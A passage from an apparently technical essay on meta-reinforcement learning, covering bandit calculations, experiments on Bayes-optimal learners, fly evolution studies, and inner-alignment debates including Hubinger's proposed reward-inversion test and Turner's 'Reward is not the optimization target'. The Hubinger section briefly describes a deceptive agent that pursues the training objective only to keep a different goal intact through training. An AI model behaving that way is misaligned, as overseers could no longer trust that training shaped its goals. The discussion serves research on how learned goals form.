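Suppose the left machine paid 60% of the time in every training lifetime, while the right machine's rate was redrawn between 0 and 1 for each lifetime. Before the player tries it, the right machine has an expected payout of only 0.5 coins per pull. A player with T pulls remaining can play the left machine every time, for an expected 0.6T coins, or try the right machine once and then commit to whichever looks better.

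The trial pays off half the time. The right machine's expected rate then rises to 2/3, so the player stays with it. Otherwise it falls to 1/3 and the player goes back to the left machine at 0.6. Each remaining pull is worth the average of 2/3 and 0.6, about 0.633, so the whole plan is worth

0.5 + (T − 1) × 0.633.

| Pulls left | Never try the right machine | Try it once, then commit |
|---|---|---|
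| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

The trial costs a tenth of a coin on average and gains a thirtieth of a coin on every later pull, so this plan gives a net gain when more than four pulls remain. A Bayes-optimal player can do slightly better by reconsidering after every pull, because a blank that follows a coin is a reason to return to the left machine. For that player, the trial is worthwhile with exactly four pulls left (2.433 coins against 2.4), but not with three.

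Whether it is worth trying the right machine depends on how its rate was drawn during training. If the rate had been 0 in half the lifetimes and 1 in the other half, a single pull would reveal it, and trying the machine would be worthwhile even with only two pulls left. If the rate had always been 0.5, trying the machine would never be worthwhile. The right machine's rate averages 0.5 under all three task distributions, but the best fast learner explores to a different extent under each.

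The outer loop's objective matters as much as its tasks. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves of an expert who knows both payout rates. The expert plays the right arm whenever that arm's rate is above 0.6, which happens in 40% of lifetimes. With no evidence, the network's best prediction is therefore that the expert plays right with probability 0.4, and the network plays right with the same probability. It would do this even on the last pull, when exploring is useless. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained this way approximates Thompson sampling, which generally earns less than Bayes-optimal play. Vintix II also learned from what skilled demonstrators would do, so its training resembles this case.

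### Comparing trained networks with optimal players

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for the researchers to compute the optimal strategy. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as tosses of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with all-or-nothing rewards and two with amounts that varied around an average. Every lifetime had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task.

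For prediction tasks, they gave the network and the optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their predicted probabilities were. For bandits, they compared rewards, since several policies can be equally good. Their optimal bandit player used Gittins indices, which are only approximately optimal in games this short. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal predictor and bandit player on these measures. The ten networks trained on each task behaved differently early in training but ended up with nearly the same strategy. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse.

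Two players can score equally but work differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the players' internal states. Their method borrows simulation from computer science. One state machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be consistently translated into states of the first so that, given the same inputs, the first passes through the translated states and produces the same outputs. If each can simulate the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

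Trained networks match the optimal player only approximately. The researchers reduced each network's activations to between two and four numbers, as many as the optimal player needed for its statistics. These numbers captured between 88% and 97% of the variation in the activations. A separate small network then learned to translate between them and the optimal player's statistics, and the researchers measured how well the states and outputs agreed on lifetimes the small network had not seen.

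The optimal player gave nearly the same outputs as the trained network when it acted on counts translated from the network's activations. In the other direction, the network ran from activations translated from the optimal player's counts, and on some tasks its outputs were noticeably different from the optimal player's.

Mikulik and colleagues think the trained networks kept distinctions that the optimal player discards. The optimal player is in the same state after "heads, tails, heads" as after "tails, heads, heads", because both contain two heads and one tail, but the network may be in a different state after each. Both network states can be translated into the optimal player's single state, but no translation can turn that one state back into two. Translating from the optimal player to the network may also have been a harder test because the researchers derived only a few main components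 of the activations from the counts and filled in the rest with average values.

The internal comparison is less informative than the comparison of outputs, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that translated well into counts. A large random network sends nearly every history to a different pattern of activations, so the activations contain the information about counts, and a flexible translator can recover it.

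One NeurIPS conference reviewer of the machine-learning paper *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) took the weaker direction more seriously than Mikulik and colleagues did. The reviewer suggested that the extra distinctions might reflect accidental patterns in the training data and so lead to different behaviour on new tasks. Mikulik and colleagues had tested only on the kinds of task they trained on. Another reviewer was unimpressed by the use of 100 million training steps for a two-armed bandit and doubted that the result revealed much about harder problems.

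Mikulik and colleagues qualify their claim similarly. They expect Bayes-optimal behaviour if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and acknowledge that either condition may fail on complex tasks.

Later work suggests that training on reward alone does not fully determine how a network stores its evidence. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied the same simulation test to RL² networks and to networks with extra modules that learned to make predictions. On a two-armed bandit, the extra modules brought the internal states closer to the Bayes-optimal ones.

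### The dispute over learned optimisers

In 2020, Adam Scholl started a long argument on the Alignment Forum with a post about a 2018 brain model that used the same kind of network. The researchers reported that one learning algorithm had appeared inside another without their setting out to build it. Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of a learned optimiser, took it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards producing them, and found it alarming. Scholl was also puzzled that, if brains work this way, people do not regularly come to catastrophe as a result.

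Ortega and colleagues had already given a reason to expect fast learners to arise without being planned. If a network with limited memory trains on one endless stream of data, its memory eventually returns to a state it has been in before. The stretches between such returns act like separate lifetimes with different hidden tasks. They warned that designers cannot easily control what a network learns to learn under these conditions.

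Rohin Shah, in a comment, called the bandit results basic theory. An environment is partially observable if something relevant is hidden from the agent, as the payout rates are here, and the best policy in such an environment generally has to depend on what the agent has seen so far. Shah saw no deeper difference between a network that plays slot machines by looking at which pulls have paid and one that plays the video game Pong by looking at where the ball is. Shah therefore considered the bandit results almost no evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm. As for whether a trained agent can adapt without changing its weights, Shah could not imagine an intelligent agent that did not. One of the NeurIPS reviewers similarly described drawing a task as the first random step of a single, larger, partially observable problem, for which the network learns a policy.

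Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", agreed that the experiments reveal little about a model's internal structure. He explained the fast learning by arguing that the outer loop can respond to an action only after the network has taken it, so if a good action requires working something out first, the network has to do that itself.

Abram Demski at first considered the results significant evidence that learned optimisers are common, but called the evidence small after the exchange. Even so, thinking the matter through raised Demski's estimate of how often unintended goals will be a problem. Demski distinguished search, which generates possible actions or plans and compares them, from control, which steers towards a result by reacting to what happens, as a thermostat does. People call both optimisation, and a fast learner might use only control.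 Demski added that this might not be much comfort, since a network that made the same choices as a searching agent without searching would be just as worrying.

Demski also doubted that there is a sharp line between learning and having a good model of the data. A network that predicts the weather in a place where rain tends to follow rain will predict more rain after one rainy day, which looks like learning from a single example. If longer wet spells are also more likely to continue, its predictions will keep improving as the rain goes on. If the patterns are varied enough, the network needs something close to a general method for finding patterns, but there is no single point at which modeling the data becomes learning. The counting formula for slot machines can also be described as either learning or a model of the data.

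Other participants argued about how simple the fast learner could be. One suggested that it might only repeat whatever had paid recently. Another replied that these networks track the statistics a Bayes-optimal player needs, which a win-stay rule (stay after a coin, switch after a blank) does not. The difference is measurable. On two random machines, the win-stay rule earns about 59 coins in 100 pulls, compared with 50 for random play and 67 for perfect knowledge. A player using it would also leave a machine after a single blank, even if the machine had just paid ten times in a row, while the formula would still put that machine's rate at 11/13. The findings of Mikulik and colleagues support the reply, at least for games of 20 pulls.

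This answers the suggestion about win-stay rules but does not resolve Shah's objection, because a network can keep good statistics without searching. An optimal player could use its counts to choose an action by working through every possible continuation of the game, which would be search, or it could have the answers stored in its weights. Ortega and colleagues describe the trained network's Bayesian updates as amortised, meaning that training has in effect computed them in advance. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the networks of Mikulik and colleagues could not look ahead the way chess programs do, and did not need to because the best choice in a bandit is a fairly simple function of the counts. On present evidence, these particular networks are better described as controllers than as searchers.

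Richer tasks could change that, because a network cannot store a precomputed answer for every state of the evidence when the task distribution is wide enough. It could instead plan, approximating Q(e, a) by considering a few likely tasks and working out where each action leads in each of them, then choosing the action that does best on average. The bandit experiments don't show whether larger networks do this.

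### A transformer that provably improves its policy

The dispute was over what might be happening inside a network whose workings nobody could read. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) instead specifies weights that make a small transformer carry out a known reinforcement-learning algorithm. Earlier work had done this for policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward a fixed policy will bring. This paper does it for policy improvement, which uses experience to find a policy that earns more reward.

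Their main example is SARSA, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of numbers w for estimating the value of each action. A second list, φ, describes an action and the situation it was taken in, and the estimated value is the product w·φ. After each step SARSA computes an error,

δ = r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ,

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and φ′ the description of the next situation and action. If things went better than w predicted, δ is positive. The algorithm then adds α times the average of δφ over the recorded steps to w, where α is a small step size.

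The transformer's input has one column per step, containing φ, γφ′ and r, and a last column containing 1 and the current w. One weight matrix turns the last column into the list (−w, w, 1). The dot product of that list with a step's column is exactly δ. A second matrix picks φ out of the column and scales it by α. The attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, adds up the results and produces the new w. An outside program uses w to pick actions, records what happens, and feeds the record back in. The transformer's weights stay fixed, so only w improves. Liang and Lai also give weights for an actor-critic algorithm.

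They then showed that training can find such weights. The outer loop trained the transformer to reproduce the updates of a SARSA teacher, instead of training it on reward. It used 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions each. The weights that mattered came to match the theoretical ones almost perfectly. On 100 new tasks, the transformer's policies improved in step with the teacher's and approached the best possible returns.

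The guarantee for training is weaker than the guarantee for the weights. Liang and Lai prove that training converges only for linear attention, a simplified version of what language models use, and only if training starts close enough to a solution and the tasks are sufficiently varied. In their experiments, a single standard softmax unit did not match the teacher. They cite a second 2026 paper, by Zixuan Xie and colleagues, on in-context reinforcement learning in softmax transformers.

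This proof settles one part of the 2020 argument. Frozen weights can literally contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an identifiable error term and step size. But SARSA does not search through plans, and it is not Bayes-optimal. If a slot machine's estimated payout rate is 0.5 and the step size is 0.2, a coin followed by a blank brings the estimate to 0.48, while a blank followed by a coin brings it to 0.52. A Bayes-optimal player's estimate would be 0.5 in both cases, because only the counts matter. So a network can learn by reinforcement without tracking Bayesian statistics, and it can do either one without searching through plans.

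### Optimal play without a stored goal

A network can also play optimally without storing a goal. In the game with a 60% machine on the left and an unknown one on the right, playing right until it first fails to pay, then playing left, is Bayes-optimal when four pulls remain and earns 2.433 coins on average. A network that followed this rule would not represent coins as worth having, or even keep a complete count. Another network could store the value of a coin and work through all possible continuations before each pull. Both would earn the same during training, so optimising J would not favour either one.

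If the value of a coin changed, the first network would behave as before. The second could use the new value in its calculation, provided its input indicated that value.

In the SARSA transformer, by contrast, the only trace of a goal in the weights is an entry that copies the number in the reward position into the error term, so w comes to estimate whatever number the experimenter puts there. Liang and Lai built a reward position into the input and trained the transformer on the teacher's updates, so their result shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that RL² networks have it.

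Bayes-optimality constrains what a fast learner has to keep in its activations. If something varies from task to task and affects the best action, the activations must carry evidence about it. A maze network that returns quickly to a target it found on its first attempt must be holding information about the target's location, because the target was somewhere else in other lifetimes. In the slot-machine games, coins were good in every lifetime, so this fact can be built into the weights and the activations need not represent it.

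Bayes' rule implies that if the prior ρ(M) is zero, P(M | e) is also zero for any evidence e. An ideal fast learner whose training contained no task with harmful coins would therefore always assign zero probability to coins being harmful, however long its lifetime.

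## What training fixes in advance and what it leaves to learning

Even an ideal fast learner can miss possibilities that did occur in its training, if they were so rare that looking for them would lower its average reward. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when this happens and found that the same outer loop, training the same kind of network, sometimes produces an agent that learns and sometimes one with a fixed habit.

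The result depends on three features of training:

- **Diversity of tasks** is how much the tasks differ from one lifetime to the next. Lange and Sprekeler call it ecological uncertainty.
- **Difficulty of learning** is how much experience it takes to find the best behaviour for the task at hand. A behaviour can be quick to carry out and still slow to discover.
- **Length of life** is the number of steps available for exploring and then profiting from what exploration found.

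A habit is enough when the same behaviour is best in nearly every task. It can also be best when tasks differ greatly, if a lifetime is too short for the agent to identify its task and still benefit from knowing it.

### A slot machine with one safe arm

Lange and Sprekeler used a two-armed bandit in which one arm always pays 0. The other arm has a mean payout μ, drawn anew for each lifetime from a normal distribution centred on −1 with standard deviation σₚ. Its individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ. A larger σₚ makes tasks more diverse, a larger σₗ makes learning harder, and each lifetime lasts T pulls.

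The player pulls the uncertain arm n times and then spends the rest of its life on whichever arm looks better. If r̄ is the average payout it has seen, its estimate of μ is

μ̂ = ( −1/σₚ² + n·r̄/σₗ² ) / ( 1/σₚ² + n/σₗ² ).

This is a weighted average of −1, the value to expect before any pulls, and r̄. With spread and noise both equal to 1, a single payout has to exceed 1 to bring the estimate above 0, but the average of two payouts only has to exceed 0.5. The best number of exploratory pulls is

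n* = the n that maximises −n + (T − n) · E[ μ · P(μ̂ > 0 | μ) ].

The −n term is the expected loss from exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The other term is the expected income from the remaining pulls. The player stays with the uncertain arm only if μ̂ is above 0, and otherwise goes back to the safe arm and earns nothing. Lange and Sprekeler call this plan Bayes-optimal, but it is the best only among plans that fix n in advance, because a player who could stop exploring after one terrible payout would do slightly better.

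The trade-off is easiest to calculate in a simplified version of their model with no noise. One pull then reveals μ exactly, so a second exploratory pull would be pointless. Compared with always playing safe, exploring once gains

−1 + (T − 1) · E[ max(μ, 0) ].

For a spread of 1, the expectation is about 0.083 per pull. For a spread of 0.5 it is about 0.0042.

| Spread | Lifetimes in which the uncertain arm is better | Pulls | Gain from exploring once |
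|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100 | +7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 100 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 500 | +1.1 |

At a spread of 1, exploring breaks even at about 13 pulls. At 0.5 it takes about 237, because the uncertain arm is rarely better and, when it is, usually only by a little. So on the same machines with a spread of 0.5, always playing safe is the right habit for a player with 100 pulls but not for one with 500.

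Noise reduces the benefit of exploring. With a spread of 1, a noise of 1 and 100 pulls, the best plan is to explore twice, and the expected gain is about 2.3, down from 7.2 without noise. With a noise of 2, no number of exploratory pulls is worthwhile. The uncertain arm is still better in 16% of lifetimes, but on average the player would lose more reward finding out which ones than it would gain from knowing.

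### Networks that learn not to learn

To see whether real networks behave this way, Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks, with the same size and inputs as those of Wang and colleagues, on many combinations of spread, noise and lifetime. They then tested the networks with an uncertain arm whose mean was always −1, so that every pull on it counted as exploration. The networks explored roughly where exploration is worthwhile according to the formula, and avoided the uncertain arm elsewhere. With longer lifetimes, they explored for more combinations of spread and noise, as predicted.

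In another test, the uncertain arm was the better one. A network trained where exploring was worthwhile learned this and switched to it, and its activations settled into different patterns depending on which arm was better. A network trained where exploring was not worthwhile kept playing the safe arm, and its activations settled into the same pattern either way.

Training 1,000 networks near the boundary, on the side where learning was slightly better, produced different strategies. Some networks never chose the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned, even though they all had the same task distribution and differed only in their random starting weights. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

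A worked example shows how one training set-up can lead to both. With a spread of 1, a noise of 2 and 200 pulls, the formula gives these expected gains over playing safe:

| Exploratory pulls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

Five exploratory pulls earn more reward overall than none, but a single pull earns less, because one noisy payout reveals too little to make up for the reward lost by exploring. Small weight changes that add a little exploration to a network that never explores therefore lower its reward, so the outer loop can get stuck there. Lange and Sprekeler found it important to begin training with a bonus for random play and gradually withdraw it.

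So a description of the training tasks may not be enough to tell what training has fixed in a network's weights. Two networks can have the same training objective and earn nearly the same reward, yet only one would detect that the uncertain arm had become valuable.

### Short lives and small rewards

Lange and Sprekeler also trained networks to move around a six-by-six grid containing three invisible rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every lifetime. The medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places along the far edges. Each time the agent reached a reward, it went back to the starting corner and could set out again.

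Networks trained on short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one. Once they had found the large reward, they took a shorter route back to it. When too little time was left to reach it again, they went for the small one.

This flexibility did not extend to lifetimes of a different length. Reward per step fell as the test lifetime differed more from the training lifetime, in either direction. A network trained for a short life and given 100 steps kept collecting the small reward, though it now had time to find something better. The training objective gave the large reward more weight, but the network had learned a habit that suited a shorter life. An observer might mistake that habit for a preference for the small reward.

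Lange and Sprekeler note that designers who train robots in simulation have reason to train them for a short period of adaptation, because a real robot should adapt quickly, before it damages itself. But the outer loop then tends to produce robots that rely on habits or explore too little to find the best behaviour.

### How a preference becomes fixed

The habits in these experiments are choices of an arm or a route, but the same reasoning applies to a network's preferences. If something accompanied reward in every training task, the outer loop can build a preference for it into the weights. Experience can then change the behaviour only if those weights already make the network respond to the relevant evidence, and training does not favour such a response if the evidence never mattered in the training tasks.

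The network may also never receive evidence against a preference. The safe arm pays 0 whatever the other arm is like, so a player who sticks to it learns nothing about the other arm. Other habits are easier to correct because following them produces evidence about whether they are right. Suppose one machine pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and a green lamp marked the better machine in 95% of training lifetimes. A Bayes-optimal player starts with the machine the lamp marks but keeps track of the payouts. If the first four pulls all fail, the lamp is more likely wrong than right, and the player should switch.

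The calculations also show that a built-in preference can sometimes be wrong. In the example with a noise of 2 and 100 pulls, the habit of playing safe was wrong in one training lifetime out of six. It was still the best policy on average, because identifying the exceptions would have lost more reward than it gained. Lange and Sprekeler therefore conclude that evolution should hard-code some behaviours that would benefit from learning but are too complex to learn in time.

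The outer loop can also fix in advance something that the fast learner previously had to learn. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label 1,623 handwritten characters, each of which had a hidden label of 0 or 1. The context showed two labelled characters, one of which matched the character to be labelled, so the transformer could either copy the label from its context or store it in its weights. The researchers varied how often the hidden labels changed during training and how often the labels in the context were correct. They then tested the transformers with contexts that contradicted the current labels.

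When labels kept changing and the context was reliable, the transformers used the context. When labels stayed the same, they mostly came to rely on their weights, though often only after copying from the context early in training. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to genetic assimilation, which the biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies. Heat caused some fly pupae to develop wings without a cross-vein. After Waddington bred from those flies for some generations, the trait appeared without the heat.

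If preferences behave like labels, more training on unchanging tasks could stop the context from overriding a preference. The evidence for this is indirect, since these transformers learned to predict labels rather than to earn reward. The order can also reverse. Transformers trained to predict points on a wave relied on their weights first and their context later, as did those trained on only 100 characters. Ku and colleagues explain both orders by proposing that a transformer first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if the other is better in the long run. Comparing a character with two examples is easier to learn than memorising 1,623 labels.

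### When learning evolves in animals

Biologists have a similar theory, that whether learning evolves depends largely on how predictable the environment is and how fast it changes. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus on this theory, but they found few direct tests of it, and modelers defined change in different ways. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, had already complained that there were "few hard facts about how learning evolves".

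Experiments on fruit flies can supply such facts because a generation takes only about two weeks. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Stephens, describes two selection experiments. One ran for 30 generations and varied how often the best action changed and how reliably experience indicated which action was best. Together, these factors determined whether learning evolved. This broadly matches the bandit, where exploring is worthwhile only if the best arm varies enough and the payouts are informative enough.

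The other experiment ran for 40 generations and varied the reliability of smells and colours. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know without learning, reports that the experimenters did this by pairing an unpleasant taste with either colour or odour. Flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their population. So selection can leave an animal to learn the answer and still determine which cues it learns from easily. The evolved populations can't be tested further because they were lost when Dunlap's laboratory shut during the pandemic, according to the laboratory's page *experimental evolution of cognition* on Cognition on the Wing.

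Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reviews another set of fly experiments. In each generation, flies laid their eggs on either orange or pineapple jelly. One jelly contained bitter quinine at first, and hours later the flies chose again between the two jellies without quinine. The experimenters bred only from eggs laid on the jelly that had been free of quinine from the start. The quinine alternated between the jellies from one generation to the next, so an inherited preference for either fruit would have been wrong half the time. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations all the selected populations learned well. They also learned better than unselected flies to avoid a smell paired with violent shaking, so selection had improved something more general than the choice between two fruits.

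The improvement came with drawbacks that the bandit model leaves out. Female flies selected for learning had lifespans 15% shorter than unselected females, and for males the difference was 10%. Their larvae also competed less well for scarce food. Against a standard competitor strain, larvae from unselected populations made up about 80% of the survivors, but those from the selected populations only about 55%. Kawecki also reports that flies bred to age slowly or to grow on poor food became worse learners.

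In the bandit task, a network loses reward only through exploratory pulls, not by keeping an ability it doesn't use. This difference between using an ability and keeping it may also matter for transformers. When the context was always correct, Ku and colleagues' transformers kept copying from it even though the labels never changed. Evolutionary theory predicts that an animal would lose such flexibility because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that the resources a transformer needs to maintain it may be negligible, or that memorising the labels was too hard.

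Another fly experiment complicates the rule that constant conditions favour fixed behaviour. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple, for 47 generations. In half of these populations, the flies first had the chance to learn that the other fruit was bitter. Although the right fruit never changed within a population, the populations given this chance had evolved better learning by generation 46 than those without it.

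This is probably because the inherited preference was still far from complete. At generation 46, flies that had evolved with lessons favouring pineapple laid only 45% to 52% of their eggs on it without a lesson. Learning adds something while the inborn preference is this weak, but a model that Mery and Kawecki cite predicts that the advantage disappears as the preference approaches 100%. Lange and Sprekeler's formula describes the best policy, which selection or an outer loop may not have reached. Until it is reached, a fast learner can keep learning something that its weights could have supplied.

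Learning also affected how fast the inborn preference evolved. It sped up the change towards pineapple and slowed the change towards orange, which the original flies already slightly preferred. Kawecki suggests that a fly with a strong preference for the worse fruit seldom tries the better one, so it has little chance to learn, much like the player who never leaves the safe arm. A fly with a weaker bias samples both and can learn from the experience. If this is right, then where most flies start out preferring the worse fruit, learning gives an extra advantage to those with the weakest bias, and selection acts more strongly on inborn preference. The data are limited, as an insecticide accident destroyed 14 of the 39 populations at generation 27.

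Experience can also override inborn preferences. UMSL's *Biologist Aimee Dunlap discusses research on the ecology and evolution of learning* (2026) reports a talk in which Dunlap described bumblebees with an innate preference for certain flower colours. The bees keep to this preference while their surroundings stay the same, but follow what they have learned when conditions change. Like the green lamp that was right in 95% of lifetimes, the preference is a good first guess that poor results can overturn. A fast learner would acquire such preferences only if its training tasks included enough cases where the first guess fails, with lifetimes long enough for the network to discover this and benefit from switching.

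## Whether the fast learner pursues the reward it observes

A learner abandons a first guess, such as the green lamp, only when it gets evidence against that guess, and an RL² network gets most of that evidence through its reward input. During training, the outer loop uses the reward to change the weights, and the network receives the same number as an observation one step later. Once the experimenter freezes the weights, the reward serves only as an observation.

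The reading, meaning whatever number arrives through the network's reward input, is evidence about which task the network faces. For example, a coin from the left machine makes it more likely that the left machine is the better one in this lifetime. A network might use readings only as evidence, or it might also have come to pursue high readings for their own sake. Both kinds of network behave alike in training, because there the reading always equals the reward.

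### A test proposed in 2019

Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, from September 2019, proposes altering the reward input after training to see which reward the agent continues to optimise. The agent would be a recurrent network or a transformer, so it could track its return over many steps. For comparison, Hubinger also proposes one agent that never receives its reward as an input and another that receives, before each choice, the next reward that each available action would bring. He suggests variations such as adding noise to the input or first passing the reward through a randomly initialised neural network.

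The aim was to find out whether trained agents hold their goals internally or by reference to something in their surroundings. In the first case, which Hubinger calls internalisation, the outer loop encodes the goal in the weights. In the second, the agent builds a model of the world and its goal refers to something in that model. An agent might also model the training objective and pursue it only to get through training with a different goal intact. Hubinger counts this as a deceptive version of the second case.

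Hubinger's predictions are in the discussion below the proposal:

| How the agent holds its goal | Performance on the old reward | Performance on the new, observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Purely internally | good, or poor if the change confuses it | poor |
| Purely by reference | poor | good |

Hubinger called the second row the interesting case, and wanted to know what circumstances would produce it.

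The agent with no reward input is a useful control only in tasks where something else reveals how well it is doing. On plain slot machines, it would play at chance, as the network of Wang and colleagues did without its reward input. By contrast, the agent that sees the next reward for every action needs no memory if its choices affect only the next reward, because it can pick the action with the largest reward.

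No one seems to have published results from this experiment in its original form, though close variants may exist under other names. A survey from four years later, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), still listed it as a proposal. For simple slot machines, however, we can calculate what an ideal network would do.

### What inverting the input would show

The calculation below is a thought experiment, not a result from a trained network. Suppose that in every training lifetime one machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that the better machine is on the left as often as on the right. Each lifetime has 100 pulls, and the reading is 1 for a coin and 0 for a blank.

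A coin from the left machine is four times as probable if the left machine is the better one. A blank from it is four times as probable if the right machine is better. For pulls on the right machine the reverse holds. Let k be the number of readings that favour the left machine minus the number that favour the right. The odds that the left machine is better are then

4ᵏ to 1.

The Bayes-optimal player chooses left when k is above 0 and right when k is below 0. It doesn't need to explore, because a pull on either machine is equally informative. On average it plays the worse machine 1.4 times in 100 pulls and collects about 79 coins.

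The experimenter freezes the weights, makes the left machine the better one, and inverts the input, so that a coin gives a reading of 0 and a blank gives 1. The left machine then produces a 1 on 20% of pulls and the right machine on 80%. Every sequence of readings is now exactly as probable as it was in training when the right machine was better, so the network settles on the right machine. It collects about 21 coins, while its readings add up to about 79.

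A network that pursues high readings would do this, and so would one that pursues coins and uses readings only as evidence about where the coins are. Readings and coins never differed in the second network's training, and nothing in its inputs suggests that they differ now. An experimenter using the table of predictions would conclude that this network holds its goal by reference, since it does badly on the old reward and well on the new one. The prediction that an agent with an internalised goal keeps pursuing the old reward holds only if the agent can detect that reward without the readings.

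Occasionally inverting the input during training would not help by itself. If it were inverted in 10% of training lifetimes, with nothing to mark which ones, a coin-seeking network would still do best by following its readings, because they would indicate the better machine nine times out of ten.

Hubinger's noisy variation has the same weakness. If the experimenter flips a quarter of the readings at random, the two machines seem to pay 65% and 35% of the time. The network then plays the worse machine about 5.6 times instead of 1.4, regardless of which of the two things it pursues.

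Fixing the reading at 0 is even more misleading. Each 0 counts against the machine just played, so the ideal network switches to the other one and gets another 0, which makes the evidence against the two machines equal again. It therefore plays both equally often and earns 50 coins, the same as random play. An observer could easily mistake this for a loss of competence, although the network is still responding to the readings as it was trained to.

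### Adding something the network can see

We can separate the two hypotheses by giving the network a second sign of success. Suppose that in training, a gold ball rolled into view every time a machine paid out. In the test, the balls still follow the real payouts, but we invert the readings. The left machine gives a ball on 80% of pulls and a high reading on 20%, and the right machine does the opposite.

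A network that pursues balls, and used readings only to work out where balls come from, should stay on the left because it can observe that they come from there. A network that pursues the readings themselves should go right. The tray of coins described earlier tests the same distinction.

Real networks might also fall in between. Let b be +1 when the ball, or its absence, favours the left machine and −1 when it favours the right. Let o be the same for the reading. Suppose the network keeps a running tally and on each pull adds

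w·b + (1 − w)·o,

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much it relies on the balls. In training b and o are always equal, so the sum is b whatever the value of w. Every such network earns the same 79 coins, and the outer loop has no reason to prefer one value to another. In the test o equals −b, and the sum becomes (2w − 1)·b. If w is above one half, the network settles on the left machine. If w is below one half, it settles on the right. At exactly one half its tally never moves and it plays at random.

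Networks trained on the same task distribution to the same score could therefore give opposite results, as some of Lange and Sprekeler's bandit players did. An experimenter would have to train many networks before drawing a conclusion about the method.

The result would also show only which signal controls the choices. A network with a low w might pursue readings, or it might pursue hidden payouts and treat readings as the more trustworthy evidence of them. These descriptions refer to different networks only if the networks would act differently in some situation, and training has never included such a situation.

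Training could settle whether a network relies on the readings or the balls. If the readings were sometimes scrambled while the balls stayed reliable, and the outer loop still rewarded real coins, it would favour networks that rely on the balls. If the balls sometimes appeared by mistake and the readings were always right, it would favour networks that rely on the readings. The second arrangement is closer to ordinary RL², because the reward input equals the reward by construction, whereas any object in view may fail to accompany reward in some tasks. A wide task distribution should therefore push a network towards relying on its readings.

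### Adapting without a reward input

A network with no reward input can still learn within a lifetime if its other observations reveal success. In the game with gold balls, an ideal player would do just as well without the reward readings, because the balls carry the same information. The outer loop still uses reward to change the weights during training, but the trained network has no reward reading to pursue, so its weights must encode that balls are good. Once the weights are frozen, changing the reward would not affect the network, but moving the balls would mislead it. Animals similarly learn throughout life without observing their fitness.

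A network can also detect reward indirectly. In a maze where each attempt ends at the target, the termination flag and the sudden return to the start both indicate success. If an experimenter inverted only the reward input of an RL² network in this maze, the network could still recognise the target from these other signals. If it kept seeking the old goal, the experimenter could easily mistake this for indifference to the reward it observes, when the network might have been relying on the other signals of that reward.

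A network that receives reward as an input may still respond to it inappropriately. The sphere-visiting agent kept following an anti-expert even though its observations included the penalties it was accumulating.

A commenter on Hubinger's proposal suggested that an agent is less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it has no direct access to its rewards during training. The commenter also wanted separate names for an agent trained by reinforcement learning and an agent that tries to maximise reward, because people often call both an "RL agent". Hubinger replied that using the term for a reward-maximiser seemed confused, since training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it try to maximise reward.

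### Turner's argument

Alex Turner based a general argument on this distinction in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, without a built-in model of the environment. The outer loop of RL² is one such method. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

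Turner's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those for recognising trash and picking it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button, because the trainer has never rewarded it for decisions about the button. The AI even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press it again, and less trash would end up in the bin.

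Turner also disputes the argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects agents for high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that seek fitness, and it did not. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, like the red color of the doors in the maze example.

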